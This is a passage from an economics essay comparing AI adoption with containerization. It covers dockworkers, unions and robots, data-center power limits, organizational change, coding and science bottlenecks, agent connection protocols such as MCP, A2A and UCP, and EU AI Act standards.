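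Bridgman's data are also incomplete, because a freight bill leaves out much of what a shipper gains. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1972 McKinsey study of the route between Europe and Australia, where containers cut the journey from 70 days to 34. For cargo worth about £60 a ton, at an interest rate of 15%, arriving 36 days sooner saved 60 × 0.15 × 36/365, or about £0.90 a ton. Insurance fell from 24 pence a ton to 4. An exporter could get these savings even if the freight rate never changed, and the longshoremen's settlements did not take them away.

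Containers probably raised trade before they lowered freight costs, by an amount much closer to 17% or 85% than to 1,240%. The tariff cuts probably explain part of that smaller increase.

### What became of the British dockworkers

Britain gave its registered dockworkers job security. To see how much this helped them, El-Sahli and Upward followed them for 40 years, using a study that links the census records of about 1% of the population of England and Wales. They identified 397 dock laborers in 1971 and matched 361 of them with 11,886 men in other manual jobs who were similar in age, education, region and skill.

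In 1981, the dockworkers were 6.8 percentage points more likely than the matched men to have a job and 24 points less likely to have changed occupation. A 1972 agreement had ruled out compulsory redundancy, and dockworkers whose employer closed down could move to another one. The occupation still shrank by almost half in those ten years, mainly because employers hired few new dockworkers. Of 36 manual occupations comparable across the two censuses, dock work had the lowest rate of new entrants and one of the lowest rates of departure.

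In July 1989 the government abolished the dock labor scheme, and by 1992 employers had declared more than 7,200 dockers redundant. In the 1991 census, the former dockworkers were about as likely as the matched men to have a job, though 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation in the past decade. Their employment was also no lower in 2001 or 2011, and they had not died sooner. So the guarantees seem to have spared these men some of the harm from the container, instead of postponing it until 1989.

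Dockworkers did no worse than unskilled British men, but unskilled men did very badly in the 1980s. The census doesn't record pay, so some of the dockworkers may have gone into much worse jobs. The group of 361 men may also be too small to detect a difference in employment of five or six points. The study starts in 1971, when about a third of the dock jobs had already gone.

The guarantee also had costs that the study does not measure. Employers in the scheme had to keep men they did not need, and ports outside the scheme, like Felixstowe, had an advantage for as long as it lasted. The guarantee delayed the savings in wages, but it did not stop the switch to containers, which carried most of Britain's containerizable trade within a year of the 1972 agreement.

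### Unions and robots

Studies of later machines can help test whether this pattern is limited to docks. Presidente compares 53 countries between 1993 and 2013 and finds that those with stronger unions and more legal protection for workers installed more industrial robots. The link was strongest in industries with high sunk costs, such as car manufacturing. These industries also put less money into machinery that needs people to run it.

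The hold-up example explains the difference. Workers can claim part of the return only if the machine is useless without them, so a company that fears their bargaining power will prefer machines that do the whole job. A container crane falls in between, because it replaced most of the gang but still needs a few workers to unload a ship, and they can idle a very expensive vessel by not turning up. That may help explain why American dockworkers stayed well paid after most of the jobs were gone.

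Presidente warns that the link is not necessarily causal. Japan had about 100 robots per thousand workers in car manufacturing, while Ireland had five. Japan's figure was roughly the same as Belgium's and France's, although union agreements covered well under a fifth of Japanese workers, so something besides labor law matters a great deal.

Causation could also run from robots to unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), which covers 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, reports that robotization has helped weaken unions. That effect would make robots and strong unions less likely to appear together, so it can't explain Presidente's result and may have hidden part of it. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020), which uses a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, also finds more robot use where employees have formal representation, though this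 too is only a correlation.

American evidence on AI is less favorable to unions. Park, Lee and colleagues find in *From Resistance to Collaboration* that unionization holds back AI investment at American public companies, especially where workers feel their jobs are insecure. Among companies that do invest, unions can increase the resulting gain in company value, most clearly where labor relations are good.

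The most detailed numbers come from Germany, where employees can elect a works council, a body with a legal say over dismissals and working hours but no direct power to bargain over wages. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) examines plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Works councils did not make a plant less likely to adopt robots. Among 187 adopters, plants with and without councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of large fenced-off robots, usually the more productive kind, was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils.

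Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their workers while the robots were being installed. The gap between plants with and without councils grew from about 5 percentage points beforehand to about 15, then shrank. Output per worker was about 12% higher in plants with councils before the robots arrived and 30% higher afterward. The 12% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and well-run plants may be more likely to have councils, so the comparison does not prove that councils raised productivity.

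The study uses a stricter method for individual workers, comparing each production worker in an adopting plant with a similar one in a plant without robots. Works councils made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs when robots arrived. They also prevented pay cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose wages were about 3.5% higher than they would have been without a council. The protection worked mainly where unemployed workers were plentiful, because companies that struggled to find replacements kept their workers with or without a council.

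## What does AI need around it before it pays off, and how fast is that being built?

An exporter who wanted to use containers in 1966 needed a crane at both ends of the voyage, while a firm that wants to use AI needs little more than an internet connection and a subscription. The expensive equipment is in data centers, which can serve customers almost anywhere, so a firm does not have to wait for one to be built in its own city. Physical equipment therefore limits how much AI the world can run, while each firm's benefit is limited by organizational needs such as usable data, permissions and people to check the results.

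People often cite power shortages and failed pilot projects together when they argue about how fast AI will spread. The evidence for each is separate, and the two obstacles would probably ease at very different rates.

### Power, chips and the queue for the grid

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, updated its projections during 2026. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies and attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities.

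Going from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours in five years takes growth of about 15.6% a year. The extra electricity averages about 59 gigawatts over the year, roughly the output of 59 large nuclear reactors running continuously. This growth is fast for the power industry but slow compared with the growth in AI use, which has multiplied within a year at some suppliers. Most of the extra AI use will have to come from chips and models that do more with each kilowatt-hour.

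Several kinds of equipment are in short supply at once. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and Asianet Newsable's account of the November outlook adds memory and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A developer can build a power plant on site to avoid waiting for the grid, but the turbines it needs are also scarce.

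The grid is probably the slowest part to build. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that a data center takes two to three years to build and a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight. Oakland waited about as long for its deeper channel, also because a public body had to approve and build something that one customer wanted quickly.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts the projects stalled in connection queues worldwide at more than 2,500 gigawatts. That total combines wind and solar farms, batteries and large customers such as data centers, so it does not show how many data centers are waiting or for how long. The agency estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of the queue could connect in the near term if grid operators installed equipment that gets more out of existing lines and regulators let projects connect on flexible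 terms, for example by cutting their use when the grid is busy. If the estimate is right, nearly two thirds of the queue could connect through better rules and modest upgrades, without new lines.

Developers have also announced far more data centers than the grid can supply. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), reports from the IEA's November outlook that fewer than 100 planned projects would need as much power as the United Kingdom uses at peak demand. Demand for cooling is growing too, and accounts for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035 in all three of the agency's scenarios. Developers will not build everything they have announced, so the announcements are a poor guide to capacity in 2030.

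Even a finished data center may not deliver what its owner planned. Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, reviews a study of 90 California data centers, 41 of them in Santa Clara County, where water became scarcer. Sites that could switch cooling methods were more likely than others to have a documented expansion project, and this gap was about 16 percentage points larger in the county than elsewhere in the state. However, the study tracked documented projects rather than working capacity, and the electricity meters could not separate cooling from computing.

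The IEA's projections already allow for these bottlenecks and still show data centers doubling their electricity use by 2030. The physical shortages are therefore a reason to expect computing to grow more slowly for several years, but not to stop growing.

### Does the shortage reach the user?

A shortage of data centers would slow adoption if suppliers had to ration AI or charge too much for ordinary work. Neither happened at the software company that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed from January 2024 to April 2026. The company bought AI coding tools for its engineers with no limit on seats or on tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers meter AI. Spending on its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The delay came from the people who had to review the code. One well-funded software company isn't typical,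 but this case suggests that a firm can have all the AI it wants and still be slowed by other constraints.

The supply of data centers and the use of AI also affect each other. The IEA points out that how fast data centers are built depends on the returns investors expect. If firms take a long time to profit from AI, investors will pay for fewer data centers. Ports faced the same risk when they sold bonds for container terminals before they knew how much cargo would come.

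### What a firm has to change

To answer questions about a company's contracts, an AI model needs access to them. The contracts may be in several systems with different owners, and some employees may not have permission to see every contract. Someone has to connect the systems, make the AI follow the same permissions, record what it does, and decide who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

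Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, sorts these jobs into six boundaries that an AI system must cross inside a large organization: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, change management, and cost. Change management means redesigning the work around the tool and training people to use it. Costa considers it the boundary most closely tied to results and most often neglected by firms. The list is sensible and matches what the container needed fairly well, since permissions correspond to customs seals and workflow redesign to the inland warehouse.

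The numbers attached to the argument are much weaker. Costa relies on a 2025 finding by MIT's Project NANDA that about 95% of corporate pilots of generative AI produced no measurable effect on profit. That study drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments, and the models used are now well out of date. Costa explains the figure with a six-stage funnel that loses some projects at each stage. If 61% of projects survive each stage, only about 5% survive all six (0.607⁶ ≈ 0.05). But the survival rates are illustrative, and many other sets of six rates would also give 5%. The funnel shows how moderate losses could add up to a large one, but gives no evidence that they did. Costa also works for a technology services firm that sells deployment, and developed the framework from that work.

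Better models may not remove the problem of liability. If a bank lets an AI system advise customers, a more accurate system will make fewer mistakes, but the bank still needs to know who pays for those that remain. It also needs logs that a regulator will accept and someone to handle hard cases. Costa argues that a system can work technically and still be unfit for use because nobody can answer for what it does. Costa acknowledges that small firms with simple records and few legal duties have much less of this work to do.

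*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) provides better evidence that earlier reorganization helps. It examines whether firms that had to accommodate remote work during the pandemic took up generative AI faster afterward. A simple comparison would be misleading, since modern, well-run firms probably do both. Schubert therefore looks at whether a firm's competitors for workers were likely to offer remote jobs, which would force the firm to offer them too, whether or not it was otherwise ready for AI.

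A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of job postings for remote work in 2021–22 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points. Between occupations in the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. These effects are small, but few postings mentioned generative AI in those years. Job postings record what firms ask of new hires, so they miss employees who start using a chatbot on their own.

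The proposed explanation is that remote work had already forced firms to put their data online, manage access from outside the office and hire people who could run such systems. Transcripts of firms' calls with investors support this, since managers mention the same kinds of investment when they discuss remote work and AI. On this account, firms had already paid for part of what AI needed while solving a different problem, much as a transit district filled the land for Oakland's terminal. AI would then spread faster among office workers than a count of missing complements suggests.

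### The J-curve and the electric motor

Reorganization costs money before it earns any, and official statistics mostly don't count it as investment. When a firm buys a crane, statisticians record it as economic output and later as capital. When employees spend a month cleaning up records so that an AI system can read them, statisticians record their wages but no output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the result in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Measured productivity first dips because the new asset is missing from output, then rises too steeply because it is also missing from the inputs.

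In an invented example, a firm has costs of $10 million a year and sells $10 million of output. It then diverts some of its staff to reorganization for three years. In the last column, that work counts as output when the staff do it, and afterward the firm is charged 20% a year for using what they built.

| Year | Sales | Reorganization work | Measured productivity, against the start | Productivity with the work counted |
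|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.5m | $1.0m | −5% | +3% |
| 3 | $11.0m | $0.5m | +10% | +11% |
| 4 | $12.0m | none | +20% | +14% |

In year 1 the firm looks 10% less productive although nothing has gone wrong, and in year 4 it looks more productive than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software would have raised American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

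The J-curve makes disappointing results hard to interpret, because a firm wasting money on AI looks the same in its first year as one investing well. Choo cautions against assuming that weak early performance means gains will come later. Applying the theory requires separate evidence that the firm is building something useful, such as clean data or trained staff.

The usual historical model is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, in buildings several stories high and strong enough to carry the shafts. At first, owners who electrified replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts,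 which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, and many owners had no reason to tear down a factory that still worked. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design the new plants.

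The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and the share reached half only around 1920. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before. David attributes about half of that increase, statistically, to the spread of motors on individual machines.

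Electrification's lag lasted roughly 40 years, about as long as the container's in inland transport, and much of it was spent waiting for durable buildings to wear out. Many offices have nothing comparable to tear down. Their old software, contracts and habits can last a long time, but a manager can change a review procedure in an afternoon. Electrification therefore helps explain why gains come late, but it is a poor guide to how many years AI's gains will take.

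### Many adopters, uneven use

Official statistics on AI mostly measure adoption. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 5.4% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in early 2024, and close to 10% by August 2025. On a yes-or-no question like this, a firm that drafts an occasional letter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Similarly, the year a country opened its first container port doesn't show how much of its trade moved in containers.

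*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures depth of use with records from organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations, between January 2024 and March 2026. The number of tokens the product generated for its customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had adopted it by June 2025, the number grew about fourfold. If use in June 2025 was 1, total use rose by about 6 and use by these earlier adopters rose by about 3, so they account for about half of the growth.

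All groups of adopters sped up in early 2026, however long they had been customers. If gradual learning were the cause, firms that started at different times would have sped up at different times. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected all customers at once. They do not identify it, but an improvement in the product would fit. Container shipping had no equivalent, because a carrier could not improve every port and warehouse overnight.

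Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens without doing more for the customer. The data cover only one product, so a firm that appears not to use AI may be using a competitor's. All the researchers work for OpenAI or took part as paid contractors.

AI adopters were larger than other American public companies, much as in Rua's model of exporters, where only firms of a certain size could justify the fixed cost. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, against $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also previously spent more per employee on administration, sales and research, which Chatterji and colleagues treat as a rough measure of organizational capability. Among adopters, though, larger firms had less use per employee, so big firms adopt sooner but take longer to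 get everyone using AI.

Use inside the adopting firms extends well beyond engineers and technical staff, who make up only about 11% of active users at the average firm after six months. Early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their firm, while managers and executives send fewer than average. They have the authority to redesign the work, so their lighter use may slow the redesign, although a manager doesn't need to send many messages to change a procedure.

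### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effect on a whole production process, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. Programmers group their changes into a pull request, which colleagues review before the code joins the main program. AI speeds up writing code, so reviewers have more to read.

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave them twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

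The company hit its target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of it AI caused. Other statistical methods put the effect of adoption between 14% and 18%, but these estimates are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Heavy users roughly tripled their output over nine months and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply have used AI more.

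The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each person had about twice as many to review. The company made up most of the difference by having AI review pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

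AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. But the shares of changes that were later undone or needed follow-up fixes did not rise. These are coarse measures over short periods, and they would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain. The evidence suggests that the lag before AI increased the amount of code was short, because the company reduced the load on reviewers within a year. It doesn't show whether doing so removed a safeguard the company will need later.

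He and colleagues also found a pattern similar to the one in David's old factories. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports consistent evidence from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change code on their own, were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and had written almost all of the code in many of them. This suggests that adoption can be almost immediate when there is nothing old to work around.

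### Code that nobody ships, and apps that nobody opens

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data from 2022 to 2026 to track the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through each stage of development. It matches each developer who adopts an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. A comparison with developers active at the same time would fail if some of them were secretly using AI.

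The table gives the effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

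The effect shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues call this a weak-link pattern, in which a slow step limits total output however fast the others become. They estimate from the size of the decline that AI output is a poor substitute for the human effort that comes after it, which matters for models of economic growth.

Part of the decline may come from how the stages are counted. A release with three new features counts the same as a release with one, so developers could be shipping much more per release. The study also covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for themselves. But lines of code overstate progress, since AI tools tend to write a lot of them.

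How long the gap lasts depends on whether AI can take over the later stages too. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer said that AI tools can handle stages that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Reviewing a routine change probably doesn't require such knowledge, and the company in He and colleagues' study has already handed much of this work to AI. Deciding whether a product is ready for customers often does require it. The effect on releases grew with each generation of tools, from about 10% for autocomplete alone to 30% for all three, so the gap seems to be shrinking, though slowly.

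The last step, getting people to use new software, looks harder to speed up. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find good ones. AI can't give people more time to use apps, so for consumer software this limit will probably last. Business software that replaces a cost would not face the same limit, but the study does not measure it.

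### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

Science has the same problem, but the final step is harder. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research.

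Nearly half of the scientists in one study reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output. Most of the researchers who ran the study work for Google, and the scientists estimated their own hours, but a company with an interest in promoting AI had little reason to invent a bottleneck.

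Discovery can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten ideas a month and test them all. With AI it thinks of twenty and tests twelve. Its backlog now grows by eight ideas a month, although it is testing 20% more. The backlog shows that testing has become the limit, but not whether testing got faster.

Scientists also use AI mostly for the parts of their job done at a desk. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

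Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for policymakers and science funders. AI can speed up validation done at a desk, such as rerunning an analysis or checking a proof, as it has sped up code review. Laboratories can also buy robots and hire technicians to run more experiments at once, but experiments on living cells still take as long as the cells take to grow, and a trial of a drug's effect over two years still takes two years. In fields that depend on physical experiments, this waiting time looks like the most durable of the limits in the 2026 studies, and it would remain even if laboratories had all the computing power they wanted.

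## Does AI face a standards dispute like the one over containers?

AI models need connection standards mainly when they work as agents, carrying out tasks in other software. An agent needs access to databases, calendars and shops, and sometimes has to deal with another company's agent. These connections need a common format for requests and replies, much as a crane needs a container's corner fittings to be in a known place. They also need a way to establish who is asking and what that person has allowed. AI companies agreed on most of the format within a year and a half, much faster than shipping companies agreed on a standard container, but they are still working on permission and responsibility.

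### Connecting models to tools

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Until then, every new data source had needed its own connector, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Model Context Protocol*. With MCP, a software company that wants AI models to use its product runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the product can do and what information each action needs. An AI application can read the list and send requests in a fixed format.

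Connecting M models to N tools individually takes M × N connectors. A shared protocol takes M + N implementations, one for each model and one for each tool. Five models and 40 tools would need 200 connectors, or 45 implementations with the protocol. A sixth model would add 40 connectors without the protocol and one implementation with it. The saving depends on having several models and several tools, since one model with 40 tools needs 40 connectors without the protocol and 41 implementations with it.

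Anthropic's rivals quickly accepted its Model Context Protocol (MCP). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced support in March 2025, four months after Anthropic published the protocol. Microsoft backed it the same month, while Google's chief executive was still asking the public whether to follow, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI And Microsoft Back MCP Standard For Web-Surfing AI Agents*. Google had decided to adopt it by about April 10, the date of Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic's Model Context Protocol* (2025).

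In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the existing maintainers kept their role, so the transfer did more to protect rivals from future decisions by Anthropic than to change who wrote the protocol. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

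Monthly downloads of MCP's software kits rose from 97 million in late 2025 to more than 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and its earlier announcement. Downloads are a loose measure of usage because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. A better sign is that agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. Its director of AI strategy gave that figure to the protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026).

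### Connecting agents to each other

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on April 9, 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send it tasks. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version came out in March 2026. That August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google support A2A on their cloud services, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to apps.

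| Protocol | What it connects | Proposed by | Who governs it now | Rivals that accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Models and tools | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation | OpenAI and Microsoft, March 2025; Google, April 2025 |
| A2A | Agents and other agents | Google, April 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation | Microsoft and Amazon, among its founding organizations; IBM, August 2025 |
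| UCP | Agents and shops | Google and Shopify, with large retailers, January 2026 | Its own council of companies | Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, April 2026 |

The field is less organized outside these three. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) lists separate proposals for finding agents, identifying them and carrying their messages. Three unrelated protocols share the initials ACP. David Mooter, a Forrester analyst, told Branscombe that organizations were engaged in a "land grab". A company that controls how agents find services can influence which services they find, so controlling discovery is probably more valuable than controlling the message format.

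### An agent buys a bouquet

The third row of the table is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets an agent shop on a customer's behalf. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, describes its rules and Google's demonstration with a flower shop. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The shop publishes a profile at a standard web address. The profile lists what the shop's system can do (here checkout, discounts and delivery), the versions it supports and the payment services it accepts.
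2. The agent's requests carry a link to its own profile. The shop compares the two and uses the newest version of each feature that both support. If they share no version of a feature, they go on without it.
3. The agent asks for one bouquet at $35. The price travels as 3500 cents, so neither computer has to round anything. The request carries a unique label so that sending it twice does not create two orders.
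4. The shop opens a checkout and returns its number.
5. The agent applies the discount code 10OFF, and the shop returns a discount of $3.50 and a new total of $31.50.
6. The customer pays through a service on the shop's list, such as Google Pay. The shop, not the AI company, is the seller.

Google's engineers calculate that 50 assistants and 50 retailers would need 2,500 separate connections without a standard. With UCP they need 100, one profile for each retailer and one client for each assistant.

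The protocol covers identity only in part. The agent's software must check that each feature's description comes from the web domain that the feature's name implies. This check proves who wrote the description, but Rijo points out that it doesn't prove anyone should act on it. Shops can add a separate protocol, AP2, from Google and PayPal, to handle the customer's consent to pay.

### The nearest thing to a container dispute

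The closest parallel in AI to the rivalry between Sea-Land and Matson is between protocols for shopping agents. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google launched its Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) three and a half months later. OpenAI was not among the ten companies on UCP's council when the council expanded in April 2026.

But companies have not had to choose between the rival protocols. Stripe wrote one and sits on the council of the other. Walmart sold about 200,000 products through OpenAI's checkout while helping Google develop UCP. Container ships were less flexible, since one built for 35-foot boxes could not easily carry 24-foot ones.

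Walmart ended the OpenAI trial in March 2026 for a different reason. The standard worked, but according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026), customers who could buy inside ChatGPT completed purchases at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart put its own shopping assistant inside ChatGPT and Gemini instead.

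PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, since there probably won't be a single winner. Shipping lines had reason to wait because choosing the wrong container was expensive to correct, but a shop may have less reason. If replacing a connector costs $20,000 and a year's delay costs $100,000 in lost profit (both invented figures), the shop loses less by choosing now, even if it is certain to choose wrong. Walmart's results suggest that for now the lost profit may be close to zero, in which case waiting also costs little.

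### Software is easier to change than ships

MCP has already had a change that the container standard could hardly have survived. Under the old version, an AI application opened a session with a server, and the server machine that started the session had to handle every later request in it. This worked on one laptop but caused problems at large companies, which spread requests over many machines. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so each request now carries everything a machine needs to answer it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) shows the same search taking two messages before the change and one after.

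Companies that had built on sessions had to pay to adapt to the improvement. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that advertising-technology firms have to rebuild their servers. But the old software kits still exist, and features that the maintainers want to retire will keep working for at least twelve months. In the 1980s and early 1990s, by contrast, the cost of replacing ships and cranes defeated a proposal for a larger container.

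AI may also reduce the need for a standard. In 2024 Anthropic was already recommending that people use Claude to write MCP servers. Marro and Torr (2025) go further in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, arguing that an agent can translate between any two data formats and can use a website as a person would if the owner offers no other connection. On WebArena, a test of tasks on copies of real websites, the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. If agents can connect any two systems, closed systems will lose much of their hold on customers.

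No container could adapt itself like this. But the test used copied websites, and nobody was trying to keep the agents out of them, as many owners of real sites do. Cloudflare, which protects websites, sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of nonsense pages, and many sites' terms forbid automated access. Amazon blocked the crawlers of OpenAI, Google and others, then joined UCP's council eight months later, presumably because it prefers to deal with agents on terms it helps write. Marro and Torr concede that an adapter written by AI can mismatch fields and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and they warn that customers might escape the platforms only to become locked in to whichever company runs their agent.

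So AI weakens lock-in caused by incompatible formats, but does much less to weaken lock-in caused by owners who refuse access. The second kind seems likely to matter more as the first disappears.

### Trust is harder to specify

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not". Most of them work for Microsoft, which sells the controls they recommend, but the engineers building MCP servers have had the same experience. The protocol's maintainers say authorization takes up most of these engineers' integration time.

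Extending the earlier arithmetic shows why. Suppose a connector takes ten days to build, and each pair of assistant and shop also needs a day of work on permissions. With 50 of each and no standard, the total is 2,500 × 11, or 27,500 days. A shared protocol cuts this to 100 × 10 + 2,500 × 1, or 3,500 days. That saves 87%, but 2,500 of the remaining days are spent on permissions, which the protocol does not reduce. The July version of MCP made official an extension that lets a company's IT department approve a connection once for all its employees, which should reduce the permissions work too.

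Responsibility is harder still to standardize. An A2A agent does not have to reveal its instructions, plans or tools. Xiong and colleagues note that this lets companies cooperate without exposing how their systems work, but also makes errors harder to trace and blame harder to assign. A shipping container is sealed too, but it makes no decisions on the way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that A2A standardizes the messages, while companies have to establish each agent's legal authority separately. The safety of lifting a container by its bottom corners doesn't depend on the ship, but an agent's authority to spend $10,000 depends on who sent it, what it is buying and which country's law applies.

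Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five protocols against six requirements for groups of agents that make decisions together. No protocol scored more than 2 points out of 12. The scores overstate the problem, since two of the requirements are voting and recording dissent, which few companies need from their software today. The more serious gaps are that none of the five defines when an agent must hand a decision to a person, and none guarantees a tamper-proof record that investigators could use to replay what happened. Companies can add both themselves. Amazon's agent platform, for example, keeps audit logs outside the protocol. But if every company adds its own version, an auditor dealing with two companies' agents faces the M × N problem again, because each company's system works differently.

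### Standards for safety law

The standards that support the European Union's AI Act have developed at a pace closer to that of container standards. The Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, for instance those that screen job applicants. A company that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, it has to interpret the law itself and may get it wrong.

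The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the date, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028.

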